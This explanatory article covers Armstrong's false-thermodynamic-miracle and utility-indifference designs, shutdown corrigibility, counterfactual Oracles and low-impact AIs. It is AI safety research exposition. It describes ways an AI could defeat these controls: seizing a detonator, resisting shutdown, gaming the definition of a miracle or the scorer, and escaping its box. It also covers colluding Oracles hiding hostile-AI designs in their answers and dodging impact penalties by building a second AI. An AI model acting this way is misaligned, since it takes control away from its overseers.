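# False thermodynamic miracles: making an AI act as if a near-impossible event will happen

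## Utility indifference and the signal in the noisy wire

A false thermodynamic miracle is a technique from AI safety research that makes an AI act as if a nearly impossible event were certain, while the AI still correctly believes the event is nearly impossible. Stuart Armstrong, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, proposed it in March 2015 as the answer to a puzzle he had set. In the puzzle, the makers of an AI want it to believe that some event X is almost sure to happen, or at least to act as if it believed this. The makers think X is almost impossible, and the puzzle requires them to be right. The AI is much smarter than they are, knows everything they know, and must still behave sensibly when X doesn't happen.

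Armstrong's method leaves the AI's beliefs true and gives it motives that make it act as if it believed something false. The more obvious method, planting a false belief, is worse because the AI may discover that the belief is false. If it doesn't, the error can spread to its other beliefs. Thornley (2025) warns in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that an agent that is certain nobody can switch it off may start revising its physics to explain why.

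A utility function assigns a number to each possible world. For each available action, the agent multiplies every world's number by the probability of that world given the action, then adds up the products. This total is the action's expected utility, and the agent picks the action with the highest one. The conditional probability P(B|A) is the probability of B if A holds, and it equals P(A and B) divided by P(A). For a fair die, the probability of a six given an even number is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3. If the utility in some group of worlds is the same number whatever the agent does, and the agent cannot change the group's probability, those worlds add the same amount to every action's total. They therefore don't affect the choice, even if they have nearly all of the probability.

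### The AI that leaves its detonator alone

Armstrong had used a related trick five years earlier. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) imagines an AI whose makers do not fully understand its motives, so they pack it with explosives. A person holds the detonator, ready to press it at the first sign of defection. This does little against a very intelligent AI, which will plan to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person first. The makers could remove that motive by making the AI value its destruction exactly as much as successful defection. But to do so directly, they would have to know how much it values defection, and if they knew that, they could set the value to zero and would not need explosives.

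So the correction has to work without anyone understanding the utility function u. Armstrong routes the detonation through a random event, say a quantum measurement that reads 1 with very high probability and 0 otherwise. The explosives go off on a 1. Take all the worlds that share one history up to the measurement, and write U(E₁) for the AI's expected utility across those where it reads 1, and U(E₀) for the same quantity where it reads 0. The new utility v equals u everywhere except in the worlds with a 1, where

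v = u − U(E₁) + U(E₀).

The first two terms cancel when averaged over the worlds with a 1, leaving U(E₀), which is also the average over the worlds with a 0. Suppose the AI expects 100 if the device misfires and 0 if it explodes. The correction adds 100 to the worlds where it explodes, so the AI expects 100 whether the chance of explosion is 50 or 99.99 per cent. If the effort of seizing the detonator lowers utility by even 1, the AI expects 99 from a plan that includes the seizure and 100 from the same plan without it. An AI with this utility may still defect, but Armstrong argues that it will most likely leave the detonator in human hands when it does, because a plan with fewer steps is less likely to fail.

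In *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, an online discussion of the idea, one participant had trouble seeing what such an AI would do until they described it more simply, as acting as if the measurement were certain to read 0. The discussion also touched on why one should adjust the AI's utility rather than its probabilities. An AI with altered probabilities would later know that an impossible event had just happened, which is "probably not a healthy thing for an AI".

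Armstrong preferred a quantum measurement to a coin toss or mere ignorance because its probability stays fixed. Also, if the AI ever worked out that a 0 was strictly impossible, the formula would require an average over worlds of total probability zero, which means dividing zero by zero. He was also cautious about AIs that rewrite themselves. He thought such an AI would probably keep the correction but might defeat its purpose through other changes, for instance by raising the value of defection in worlds where the measurement never takes place.

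An indifferent AI has no reason to attack the detonator, but it also has no reason to look after it, which matters if people want to use it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, including Armstrong, 2015) studies this problem for an AI with a shutdown button. Corrigibility is an agent's readiness to let its makers correct it or shut it down. The paper gives the agent one utility function for normal operation and another for when someone presses the button, with a correction that equalises the two. It proves that, before the agent learns whether the button has been pressed, it acts exactly like one that believes nobody will press it. In the paper's example, the agent writes software to drive heavy machinery on a construction project. Making the machines halt on a shutdown command takes a little extra work. The agent will not do it, however small the effort and however bad the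 result of machines running on after shutdown, because any loss in the shutdown case raises the correction by the same amount.

Soares and colleagues also found a stranger fault, which they call managing the news. Suppose the agent's normal utility is 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so that just watching the coin has an expected utility of 5. If the agent builds an arm that presses its own shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, and the unpressed case is worth 10. The correction raises the pressed case to 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm.

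The 2010 formula avoids this problem, at least when the coin lands before the measurement. Armstrong had already answered a similar case, in which an AI buys a lottery ticket and sets off its explosives if the ticket loses. His correction only matches worlds with the same history up to the measurement, and in all of those the ticket has already lost.

Sources disagree about which of Armstrong's versions have the neglected machinery problem. Soares and colleagues say that another version, from a workshop paper of the same year, avoids it, though its agents still act as if they held incorrect beliefs and take bad gambles. Thornley says that all of Armstrong's versions have the problem. The algebra supports Thornley on the 2010 formula, because cutting the fuse changes only U(E₁), which cancels.

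Thornley's own POST-Agents proposal requires less of an agent. POST-agents have preferences only between possible lives of the same length, and under some further conditions they maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely shutdown is at any given time. They act as if they could not affect those probabilities, whereas Armstrong's agents act as if shutdown will never come. Armstrong's agents therefore start long projects that they will almost surely be shut down before finishing. POST-agents are also reckless, because they neglect the probabilities. In Thornley's example, one steals $2 and is nearly sure to be shut down, when honest work would have earned it $1 and very likely another $100. Cullen, Garland and colleagues extend a training method for POST-agents to language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026). Thorstad argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that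 technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce model performance.

### The wire through the gas

An agent that behaves as if one outcome were certain is a problem for a shutdown button, but the 2015 puzzle requires exactly that behavior. Armstrong therefore kept utility indifference and applied it to a different event.

A signal travels down a wire that runs through a noisy gas. It almost certainly arrives intact, but physics allows the gas molecules, by pure coincidence, to move in a way that erases the signal and writes a random one in its place. Armstrong calls such an event a thermodynamic miracle. A second AI sits at the far end of the wire. It starts up only if it receives one particular string of 100 binary digits, the "ON" code, and erases itself if it receives any other string. The makers send the "ON" code.

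The first AI, the one whose behaviour the makers want to shape, gets an unusual utility function. In every world where no miracle strikes the wire, its utility is a constant C, whatever it does. In worlds where the miracle does occur, its utility is some ordinary function u. Write X for the miracle and A for everything else that matters, including the AI's own conduct. The AI then maximises

P(not X) × C + P(X) × u(X, A).

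By assumption, the AI cannot influence X, so P(X) and P(not X) are the same for all its actions. The first term is therefore constant, and the rest is u(X, A) times a positive constant. Neither constant affects how the AI ranks its actions, so it picks the action that maximises u(X, A), as an agent certain of the miracle would.

The size of C plays no part in this. An early reader of the proposal supposed that C had to be low, so that the faint hope of a miracle could outbid it. Another reader put that right: C only has to be the same for all actions. (In an actual program C = 0 would be the prudent choice. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about sixteen significant digits, so if C is 1, differences of the size that matter here vanish in the rounding.)

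Take a miracle with probability 10⁻²⁰. That figure is far too generous to the gas, but it will do. A random string of 100 bits equals "ON" with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Before the signal arrives, the first AI faces these possibilities:

| What happens on the wire | Probability | Second AI | First AI's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No miracle, "ON" passes through | 1 − 10⁻²⁰ | runs | C |
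| Miracle writes some other string | about 10⁻²⁰ | erases itself | u |
| Miracle happens to write "ON" | about 8 × 10⁻⁵¹ | runs | u |

Suppose the AI must choose between preparing to work alone and preparing to work with the second AI, and u is 10 for the right preparation and 0 for the wrong one. Preparing to work alone adds about 10⁻¹⁹ to its expected utility, while preparing to work with the second AI adds about 8 × 10⁻⁵⁰. Both amounts are tiny, but a maximiser chooses the larger, so the AI prepares to work alone. If asked whether the second AI will start, it can still truthfully answer yes, almost certainly.

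Then "ON" arrives, as everyone expected, including the AI. This rules out the middle row of the table, and in the top row nothing the AI does affects its utility. The makers are confident that the signal just passed through, and the AI agrees, but it acts as if the bottom row were true and the gas had erased "ON" and, by a second enormous coincidence, written "ON" again. This supposed overwriting is the false miracle of the name. In the bottom row the second AI is running, so the first AI drops its earlier plan and prepares for the second AI's presence. From then on, the first AI and its makers act on the same picture of the present and differ only in the past they act on.

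This answers the part of the puzzle about how the AI can behave sensibly when X fails. The AI keeps acting after "ON" comes through, because the chance of a false miracle is never zero. One reader had expected it to stop or go into standby. It is harder to say how well such an agent does as evidence accumulates over years, and Armstrong tested this on a historical fact.

The AI prepares for solitude even though it knows it will almost certainly have to turn back, because nearly all the futures in which it turns back belong to the top row, where its actions make no difference to its utility. Among the futures where its actions do matter, those in which it never turns back outweigh the others by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, or roughly 10³⁰ to 1. An agent that cared about all the worlds would prepare for company from the start.

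The makers can get the first AI to act as if it believed almost anything, for instance that nobody will read its answer, by putting something other than a second AI at the end of the wire. Armstrong warns that the AI will think very carefully about how people would react to a real miracle, so the makers have to as well. In the wire case, they have to ask what they would do if they found that "ON" had gone in at one end and the second AI had erased itself at the other, because the first AI is planning for that future.

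Armstrong also gave a version without any gas, adapted from another forum user's design. A program called Omega runs the AI's own reasoning to find the probability it gives each of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible strings, then sends the string the AI thinks least likely. If several tie, it sends the first in alphabetical order. An AI that knows this rule cannot favour any string, because favouring one guarantees that Omega will send another. It has to give every string a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so all the strings tie and the makers know that a hundred zeros will arrive, but the AI cannot predict this. Armstrong trusts the physical design more, because it seems easier to him to define a miracle at one point in space and time than to be sure that a clever AI will not escape the computational restrictions, or that the setup will stay stable and well defined. The AI might also fail to spread its probabilities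 quite evenly, and then the makers could not be certain which string Omega would send. The gas is also preferable because in Omega's version the AI really does give a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to something that is bound to happen, whereas the utility function was meant to let it keep accurate beliefs.

### If the AI can reach the gas

Everything so far rests on the assumption that the AI can neither cause the miracle nor make it more likely. Suppose it can. Write p(a) for the probability of the miracle when the AI takes action a, and m(a) for its expected utility if the miracle then occurs. The expected utility of a is

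(1 − p(a)) × C + p(a) × m(a) = C + p(a) × (m(a) − C).

If p(a) is the same for every action, the ranking depends on m(a) alone, as before. If p(a) varies, the ranking also depends on p(a) and C. The AI then gains by making the miracle more likely when m(a) is above C, and less likely when m(a) is below C.

When C is 0, the AI can gain far more by raising the probability p than by pursuing its goals well, because p starts so small. Suppose it can either pursue its goals well (m = 10, with p at 10⁻²⁰), which is worth 10⁻¹⁹, or neglect them to tamper with the gas (m = 1, with p raised to 10⁻¹⁰), which is worth 10⁻¹⁰, a billion times as much. With C at 100, the same AI would rather protect the wire from miracles than do its work. If C were set to exactly the best value of m(a) that the AI can reach, the best action would be worth C at any probability, and tampering could not improve on it. But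 the makers would have to know that value and update it as the AI's prospects changed. Soares and colleagues raise the same difficulty about keeping an agent indifferent to its button.

Armstrong concedes that the assumption may need a specific definition of what counts as a miracle. Under a loose definition, an AI could produce one by heating the gas or paying somebody to jam the wire. A loose definition can also fail without tampering. Suppose it counts any spontaneous rewriting of any part of the signal. Rewriting one bit is far more likely than rewriting a hundred, so nearly all the "miracles" would affect a single bit, and a random bit is the right one half the time. The AI would then act as if "ON" had an even chance of getting through. That chance is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ only if the definition requires the gas to replace the whole string. Armstrong classes the question of definition as a practical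 flaw, and he was mainly asking his readers for theoretical ones. But an AI much cleverer than the people who wrote the definition would have every reason to look for a gap in it, and would be best placed to find one.

One commenter objected that an AI with this utility function would give up anything in worlds without a miracle for any gain in worlds with one, and that our world almost certainly has none. If its makers kept it boxed (cut off from the outside), it would presumably try to get out. The reply, based on the formula, was that as long as the AI cannot affect the miracle or alter its own utility function, it behaves exactly as an ordinary AI with utility u would if the miracle had happened. The commenter answered that observing this behaviour safely would require a perfect simulation of the surroundings, and that an AI which noticed an imperfection might work against the people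 running it. The other side replied that the same is true of the ordinary AI, so this is a separate problem.

The reply seems right about escape. It also explains why the AI does not wreck our world. The AI usually cannot tell our world from the miraculous one, so anything it ruined here it would also ruin there, where it cares about the outcome. That protection fails for harms that occur only without a miracle, and the wire setup makes such harms possible. Before the signal arrives, the first AI plans as if the second will never run, though in reality both will almost certainly be running soon. If the two could overload a shared power supply, for instance, and one unit of effort would prevent it, the first AI would make that effort only if it counted the overload as a loss of more than about 10³⁰ units. It will start to account for the danger once "ON" arrives, but by then it may have committed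 the power elsewhere.

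## An Oracle whose answer is erased before anyone reads it

The wire through the gas can also lead to a person. The AI at the near end is then an Oracle, a system that acts on the world only by answering questions. Its makers want it to choose each answer as if nobody would read it.

They want this because people act on what an Oracle tells them. A capable Oracle with goals of its own could flatter, bribe or blackmail its users into giving it more control, or give advice that eventually leads to its release. Even an Oracle that cares only about accuracy has a motive to influence people. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) describe a system that forecasts share prices and is rewarded when its forecasts are right. It might predict that a company's shares will be worthless within a week. If traders trust it enough, the prediction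 quickly bankrupts the company, and the system gets full reward.

The remedy appeared early on as a forum suggestion. Benja Fallenstein, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, had been looking for a tennis predictor whose predictions would not affect the matches, and had imagined an agent on the moon with no way to influence the result. The simpler suggestion was to pass the predictor's message through a randomised scrubber with a tiny chance of erasing it. The predictor would maximise its expected accuracy given that the scrubber had erased the message. People would still get nearly every prediction, because the scrubber would almost never erase one. One reader thought this mostly worked, provided that people behaved sensibly when they received a scrubbed prediction.

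In June 2015, three months after the wire example, Armstrong recommended the trick as a standard precaution for Oracles. It doesn't fit an Oracle whose accuracy depends on how readers react, but he thought it could still be partly useful. If only the first reader's reaction counts and that reader is isolated, the makers could get the Oracle to act as if a nuclear bomb would go off before the reader could talk to anyone.

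### The 2017 design

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, turned the trick into a training scheme. They assume that the Oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it values escape above everything, and that at least one of its possible outputs would get it released. If the makers always switched it off before anyone read its answer, it would have no reason to send that output, but also no reason to give a good answer. Their counterfactual Oracle therefore earns a reward only in an erasure event, when a random device hides its answer from people.

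Suppose people want to know some quantity F, such as a share price in three months, and the Oracle outputs a number o. Usually the device does nothing. The Oracle then gets zero and shuts down, and only afterwards do people read o. If the erasure event E happens, nobody ever sees o. An automatic system stores it, waits for the true value of F from a source that the makers chose beforehand, and pays a score S(F, o). The reward is

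R = I_E × S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it does not. This is the utility function from the wire example, with the constant C set to 0.

The score has to be a proper scoring rule, meaning one whose average is highest when o equals the expected value of F. Negative squared error, −(F − o)², is a common example. If F has mean μ, the average score is −(variance of F) − (μ − o)². The Oracle cannot change the variance, so its best choice is o = μ. More generally, any strictly convex function g gives a proper rule S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o). The average of this score is the height at μ of the tangent line to g at o. The tangent line lies below g except where it touches, so the average is highest at o = μ.

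With the erasure included, the expected reward for an output o is

P(E) × E(S(F, o) | E).

The output o does not change P(E), and it cannot affect F after an erasure because nobody has read it. The best output is therefore E(F|E), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. An escape message gets no reward in the episodes where people read it, and it scores poorly in the erased episodes because it is a bad forecast of F.

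The main change from 2015 is that the unlikely event must sometimes actually happen. The AI in the wire example already understands the world well enough to work out what would follow a miracle, so the miracle only has to be physically possible. The 2017 Oracle has to learn, and it learns about F only from erased episodes. At the probability of 10⁻²⁰ used for the gas, an Oracle that answered a billion questions a second would wait about 3,000 years for its first erased episode. The makers therefore need a device that fires far more often, and they lose an answer each time it does.

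As with the gas, the makers have to prevent the Oracle from influencing the device. For instance, squared-error scores are never above zero, so an Oracle rewarded with them would try to prevent erasures. Armstrong and O'Rourke also assume that the Oracle can't manipulate the automatic scorer.

### Twenty-six companies

To show what such an Oracle learns, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Its only input is the company's identity. If nobody sees the forecast, company number i makes a profit of 26 − i, so profits run from 25 down to 0. If people do see it, investors and consumers respond, and the profit is 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. For example, if the Oracle forecasts 6 for the company that would have made 6, and people read the forecast, the company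 makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8.

As the number of erased episodes in the experiment grew, the network's mean squared error in those episodes went to zero. Its error for public forecasts did not, because it kept forecasting what each company would have earned without a forecast. Under the profit rule, a fully trained network's public forecasts are too low by 30% of those earnings, which gives a mean squared error of about 19 if every company comes up equally often.

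A network scored on its public forecasts would have learned to forecast 10.5 for the same company, because 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 is 10.5. That forecast would be exactly right, but only because people had read it. The experiment shows that training on erased episodes leads the network to forecast 6 instead. It does not test whether the design can contain a manipulative Oracle, because this network cannot plan or persuade anyone.

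### After an erasure

Suppose the device has just erased the forecast of 6. The person who asked still wants a number and would naturally ask a backup Oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this. If the original Oracle predicts that a backup will be used, E(F|E) describes a world where people read the backup's forecast instead of one without forecasts. In the company example, the backup forecasts 6 and the profit becomes 7.8, so the original Oracle's best answer is also about 7.8, ignoring the small chance that the device erases the backup's answer too. With two backups, its answer would be about 8.9. With an endless supply, its answer would rise to 10.5, the self-fulfilling forecast that the design was supposed to prevent.

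A reader of Armstrong's post *Oracle paper*, which announced the design, asked why the Oracle could not assume that all its future answers would be erased too. Armstrong replied that if each erasure has probability ε and people ask n times, the Oracle would be answering for an event of probability εⁿ. After n erasures the person asking would probably be very frustrated, and their frustrated behaviour would shape every answer. He preferred to make ε smaller and keep the ban.

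In the tennis discussion, a reader had suggested the opposite, using a chain of Oracles on purpose in case people did not behave sensibly after an erasure. The lowest Oracle outputs nothing, and each one above it predicts what would happen if the one below took its place. The reader wanted to stop at about three, because nobody knows which self-fulfilling answer a very long chain would settle on.

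An erased answer is also hard to score if the outcome depends on someone acting on it. An Oracle asked whether a medical treatment will work has a reason to answer well only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure, without having seen the answer. But people may be asking in order to decide whether a test is worthwhile. To use the Oracle for this, they would have to commit to running some tests blind, on average one for every hundred questions if ε is one in a hundred. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept the restriction and limit the Oracle to questions that people can specify fully in advance. Several questions can share one erasure, with their scores added together.

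### Learning from rare erasures

A small ε lets people keep most of their answers but gives the Oracle little to learn from. If ε is one in a thousand, 5,000 training episodes take about five million questions. The company experiment leaves most of these out because it counts only erased episodes. Meanwhile, people are reading the answers of a half-trained system. One critic feared that such a system, still choosing outputs more or less at random, might produce an escape message before it had learned anything useful. Another reader thought the chance of this was infinitesimal, since nothing in the training favours escape messages. The critic also worried that the zeros from unerased episodes would mislead the system about which answers are good. The makers can easily fix this by skipping the learning step in those episodes. They can also train the system in the ordinary way before anyone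 relies on it.

Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, explained the design in terms of ordinary machine learning. An erasure means that the current episode has been randomly selected for training. Most systems learn from a fixed set of labelled examples before they go into use, and the world then drifts away from those examples. This Oracle keeps learning while it is in use. Wei Dai took the case for random selection from Paul Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. If an episode is selected after the system has answered, and the system cannot predict the selection, then training episodes cannot differ noticeably from the others, so a system that behaves well in training should behave well in use.

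Wei Dai nevertheless thought it wrong or misleading to call the 2017 designs safe, partly because training may not produce a system that cares only about its score in the current episode. A system that also cared about later episodes could gain from an escape message that people read next week. Armstrong had answered a similar objection to his announcement by saying that people choose the Oracle's utility function, so they can define it to cover a single episode and train the Oracle that way. That works for a utility function that someone writes down, but a trained network might learn a different aim that earns the same scores in training.

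Alex Turner objected that the scorer is a physical machine, which a capable Oracle might tamper with. Wei Dai at first thought that a simple enough scorer would make this much less likely. But even an Oracle that tried to reduce its actual error, rather than tamper with the scorer, could do so by changing the outcome it has to predict, if it could break out of its box. Wei Dai concluded that the makers need a system that minimises its error while pretending it has no influence on the outcome, even when it does, and called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent". So training has to produce much the same motivation that Armstrong's utility function stipulates.

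### Oracles that reward one another

The proof that the best answer is E(F|E) assumes that once the device has erased an answer, nothing in that answer can affect the reward. Armstrong later pointed out how two Oracles could get around this. Oracle A uses the last digits of its answer to hide the design of a hostile AI that will give Oracle B the highest possible reward, and Oracle B does the same for A. When the device erases A's answer, people will probably still read B's. If this leads to the AI that B designed being built, that AI rewards A. Neither Oracle gains from its own message, but each sends one because it expects another Oracle that reasons the same way to do so too, and changing the last digits makes its answer only slightly less accurate.

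Whether Oracles would do this depends on how they make decisions, as Armstrong acknowledged. An Oracle that considers only what its own output causes has no reason to include the message. Building just one Oracle, or using a single erasure for all of them, isn't enough to prevent this if an Oracle suspects that others exist elsewhere.

A commenter replied that causal reasoning would not always help. In the commenter's example, one Oracle forecasts share prices and another forecasts crop yields, each by simulating a world without itself. In the crop Oracle's simulation, the share-price Oracle publishes figures that encode a hostile AI, which takes over farming and writes its own code into the harvest figures. The crop Oracle then reports those figures. The same happens with the roles reversed, and each forecast is correct for the world it describes. The commenter suggested a possible fix,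 in which each Oracle blanks out every process in its simulation that performs the same computation as it does.

A more ordinary problem came up in the discussion of Wei Dai's post. If several groups train market Oracles with separate erasure devices, then when one group's forecast is erased, the other groups' forecasts may still be public. Each Oracle then learns from outcomes that the others have influenced, and may learn to make manipulative forecasts as a result. The groups could avoid this by sharing one random number generator, if they knew about each other and agreed to cooperate.

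The 2017 paper's other design, the low-bandwidth Oracle, has a related weakness. It may choose only from a short list of answers its makers believe are safe. But if 5 bits is the longest message they trust, two Oracles that each supply half of a 10-bit answer can together send something dangerous. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow splitting an answer only where people can check and reward one half before they ask for the other.

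### Erasure inside a model

No real answer has to be erased if the erasure happens only in a model. Everitt and colleagues draw the counterfactual Oracle as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show what affects what. Their diagram is a twin network, which contains two copies of the world. People read the answer in the actual copy but not in the counterfactual one, and the reward depends on the answer and the counterfactual copy. The answer still affects the actual world, but the actual world doesn't affect the reward, so the Oracle has no incentive to make its predictions come true.

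Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, builds a similar split into the agent. The agent learns a model of its real surroundings, makes an edited copy called the planning world, finds the best action there and then performs it in reality. An Oracle's only action is to display text on a screen. In the planning world people always see a blank screen. The Oracle finds the text that best predicts what happens to them there, then displays that text in the real world.

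This saves the lost answers, but the learning system has to predict what people do when they see a blank screen, and its records contain no blank screens. Holtman interprets the random erasures of 2017 as exploration that supplies this missing data. The records may also include times when people received the answer to a different question, which told them as little about the present one as a blank screen would. Without real erasures, though, nobody checks a forecast against an episode in which it went unread, so a mistake about such episodes could last. Backup Oracles also remain a problem, because people in the planning world might turn to one whenever they see a blank screen.

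The same gap appears in the Scientist AI, a proposed system that would predict the world without having goals in it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) repeats the point that an Oracle acts through its users, and warns that even a purely predictive AI might be able to choose among several self-fulfilling predictions. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) draw on the 2017 Oracle for their solution but change the question. In training, they would ask the system only how likely an event would be if it gave the answer q, for various values of q. For the company in the experiment, the forecasts would be 7.8 if the system publishes 6 and 10.5 if it publishes 10.5.

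*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) treats the published answer as set from outside, so that each of these questions has a single correct answer. Separate code then selects what to publish, using written criteria that people can audit. The predictor trains on a fixed dataset. What happens after people read its answers cannot affect its score in that training run or be used to choose between versions of it, though it may enter the data for a later run. This rule serves the same purpose as the erasure without hiding anything. But the predictor now has to predict how people would respond to many answers that nobody has published, which is Holtman's problem on a larger scale. Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating such counterfactuals accurately remains an open problem.

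In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) questions whether people should ask an Oracle what would happen if no one read its answer, since anyone who reads the answer knows that assumption is false. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and the answer will affect how hard people work and how much investors put in. If the Oracle gives no answer, the chance is 40%. If it says 40%, the chance falls to about 31%. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each be accurate once announced, but by picking one, the Oracle would be choosing the startup's chance of success.

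Heitzig would have the Oracle report a set of values instead. The set starts with the no-answer forecast of 40%. The Oracle adds whatever values would result if people were told any part of the set so far, and repeats this until no new values appear. A fixed rule then determines the answer, so the Oracle has nothing to choose. For the founder, the set covers everything from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered values up to 40%. A variant that includes all three self-fulfilling forecasts runs from 10% to 90%, which gives her very little information.

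Heitzig's objection is convincing for the founder, whom a plain 40% would mislead, but weaker for warnings. As Holtman points out, people who ask an Oracle about future risks want self-defeating predictions. Suppose a bridge will collapse unless someone hears of the danger and repairs it. An Oracle whose answer had to be right after publication could not simply say "it will collapse", because someone would then repair the bridge, or "it will stand", because nobody would. The counterfactual Oracle can say that the bridge will collapse.

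## Two low-impact AIs aiming one laser

An Oracle can warn that a bridge will collapse, but somebody else has to repair it. People may also want an AI that does such work itself, and then even a modest goal becomes dangerous if the AI is powerful enough. An AI with the goal of filtering spam could shut down the internet, and one with the goal of curing a patient's cancer could kill the patient and every cancer cell with her. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, which appeared online in 2017, do not try to list everything such an AI must avoid. They want it to pursue its goal while leaving the world close to how it would have been without the AI. Its utility function is

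U = u − μR.

Here u is the goal, R is a penalty for changing the world, and μ sets how much the penalty counts. Because u has an upper limit that the AI can nearly reach fairly easily, the AI can't make up for a large penalty by filtering ever more spam.

### The world without the AI

To work out R, the AI compares the real world with one in which it never started. For this comparison, the wire through the gas carries the AI's own "on" signal. X now means that the signal gets through, and "not X" means that the gas blocks it, a near-impossible event that would leave the AI off. The AI estimates how the world would look if the signal were blocked, and tries to keep the real world close to that. The estimate is conditional on the signal being blocked, so it doesn't matter how unlikely that is. Unlike the AI in the earlier wire example, this one doesn't act as if the near-impossible event had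 happened.

Every action moves atoms, so no AI can leave the world exactly as it would have been. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe the world by a huge number of coarse variables, perhaps billions, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Write V for a full list of values, one for each variable. One of their penalties is the largest difference the AI makes to the probability of any such list:

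R = max over V of |P(V|X) − P(V|not X)|.

If one list's probability is 3% without the AI and 5% with it, and no other list changes by more, then R is 0.02. The AI estimates these probabilities itself, so nobody has to measure billions of variables. The makers leave out variables that directly reveal whether the AI is on, such as its own electricity use. They also seal it in a box, mainly so that people can't see it running and react.

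Using probabilities keeps the AI from being paralysed by chaos. Suppose it serves apricots instead of biscuits to a capricious voter, who then decides a very close election. The AI could not have predicted this, so its choice of breakfast hardly affects R. Choosing the variables is harder. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) retells an example in which an AI's actions slightly unbalance the Earth, which shifts the orbits of the planets over a billion years. If the variables measured only displaced mass, killing everyone would count as a trivial impact by comparison. The AI's makers therefore need some idea of what people care about, which the low-impact approach was supposed to make unnecessary.

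The formula also has a mathematical weakness, because it measures the change in probability of only one list at a time. Suppose that without the AI the future is equally likely to match any of a million lists, and that with the AI it is equally likely to match any of a different million. Each probability changes by one in a million, so R is only 10⁻⁶, although the world is certain to be different. Adding up all the changes and halving the total would give 1, the highest possible value. Armstrong and Levinstein allow for "softer" versions of their formula, and a sum like this seems better, since billions of variables will spread the probability over far more than a million lists.

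The baseline also has problems. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) tested a similar baseline, in which the agent does nothing from the start, on an agent rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt. Without the agent, the vase would have reached the end of the belt and broken. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back, so that the outcome matches the baseline. Arbital's *Low impact* describes an AI that cures cancer and then keeps the annual death statistics unchanged.

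Krakovna and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step only. But Armstrong showed in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* how an AI could escape such a penalty by building a second AI and then doing nothing itself. The original baseline still counts whatever the second AI does. Krakovna and colleagues' full method also projects what would happen if the agent stayed idle afterwards, but the discussion of Armstrong's post did not settle how well this prevents the escape.

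### Why one AI would let the asteroid hit

Sometimes nobody wants the baseline, the world without the AI, a drawback that *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) also points out. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an asteroid heading for the Earth and a laser that can deflect it if aimed correctly. A single low-impact AI would refuse to aim the laser, because saving the Earth would be an enormous change from the baseline.

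The makers could start with μ so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI acts. Armstrong and Levinstein think this is unsafe. After a million reductions with no effect, the next one might skip the safe range and lead straight to dangerous behaviour. There may be no safe range, because news that the AI had done anything at all could affect economic policy or the future of AI. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on a later impact measure and adjusts the penalty's weight during use, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur. That helps when people can tolerate occasional violations, but not when a single one would be fatal.

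Another option is to exempt one outcome from the penalty. Suppose an AI picks one of a thousand stocks, or a random device does so when the AI is off. If the chosen stock beats all the others, the makers announce this, and R compares only worlds that contain the announcement. Without the AI, the chance of an announcement is one in a thousand. The AI can make the announcement far more likely, but everything else has to look as it would after a lucky random pick.

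### Alice and Bob

Armstrong's solution for the laser, first described in his forum post *High impact from low impact*, needs no exemption. In the paper's version, two AIs, Alice and Bob, each have their own "on" signal. Alice supplies the x-coordinate for the laser and Bob supplies the y-coordinate. Alice's utility is constant in every world where Bob is on, just as the first AI's utility was constant in every world without a miracle. In worlds where Bob never turns on, Alice's utility rewards giving the correct x-coordinate and having a low impact. Bob's utility is the same with the roles reversed.

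| Which AIs are on | Laser | What the case means for Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Both (almost certain) | hits the asteroid | constant utility |
| Bob only | misses | constant utility |
| Alice only | misses | the case that Alice plans for |
| Neither | misses | Alice's baseline |

Suppose the laser uses a random setting for any missing coordinate, and one setting in a million is right. Alice gets 1 for a correct x-coordinate and 0 for a wrong one, minus a penalty of μR, where μ is 1,000 and R is the change in the probability that the asteroid hits the Earth. If Alice supplied both coordinates alone, R would be close to 1 and the penalty close to 1,000, so Alice would do nothing. But if R is calculated assuming Bob is off, a correct x-coordinate saves the Earth only if the random y-coordinate is also right. R is then about 10⁻⁶ and the penalty 0.001, so Alice expects about 0.999 for a correct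 answer. The same reasoning leads Bob to supply the correct y-coordinate. Since both are almost certainly on, the laser gets both coordinates and destroys or deflects the asteroid.

The makers get the one large effect they chose, and the penalty still covers most other large effects. If Alice escaped or hid something dangerous in its coordinate, this would normally also do harm in worlds without Bob, where the penalty would count it.

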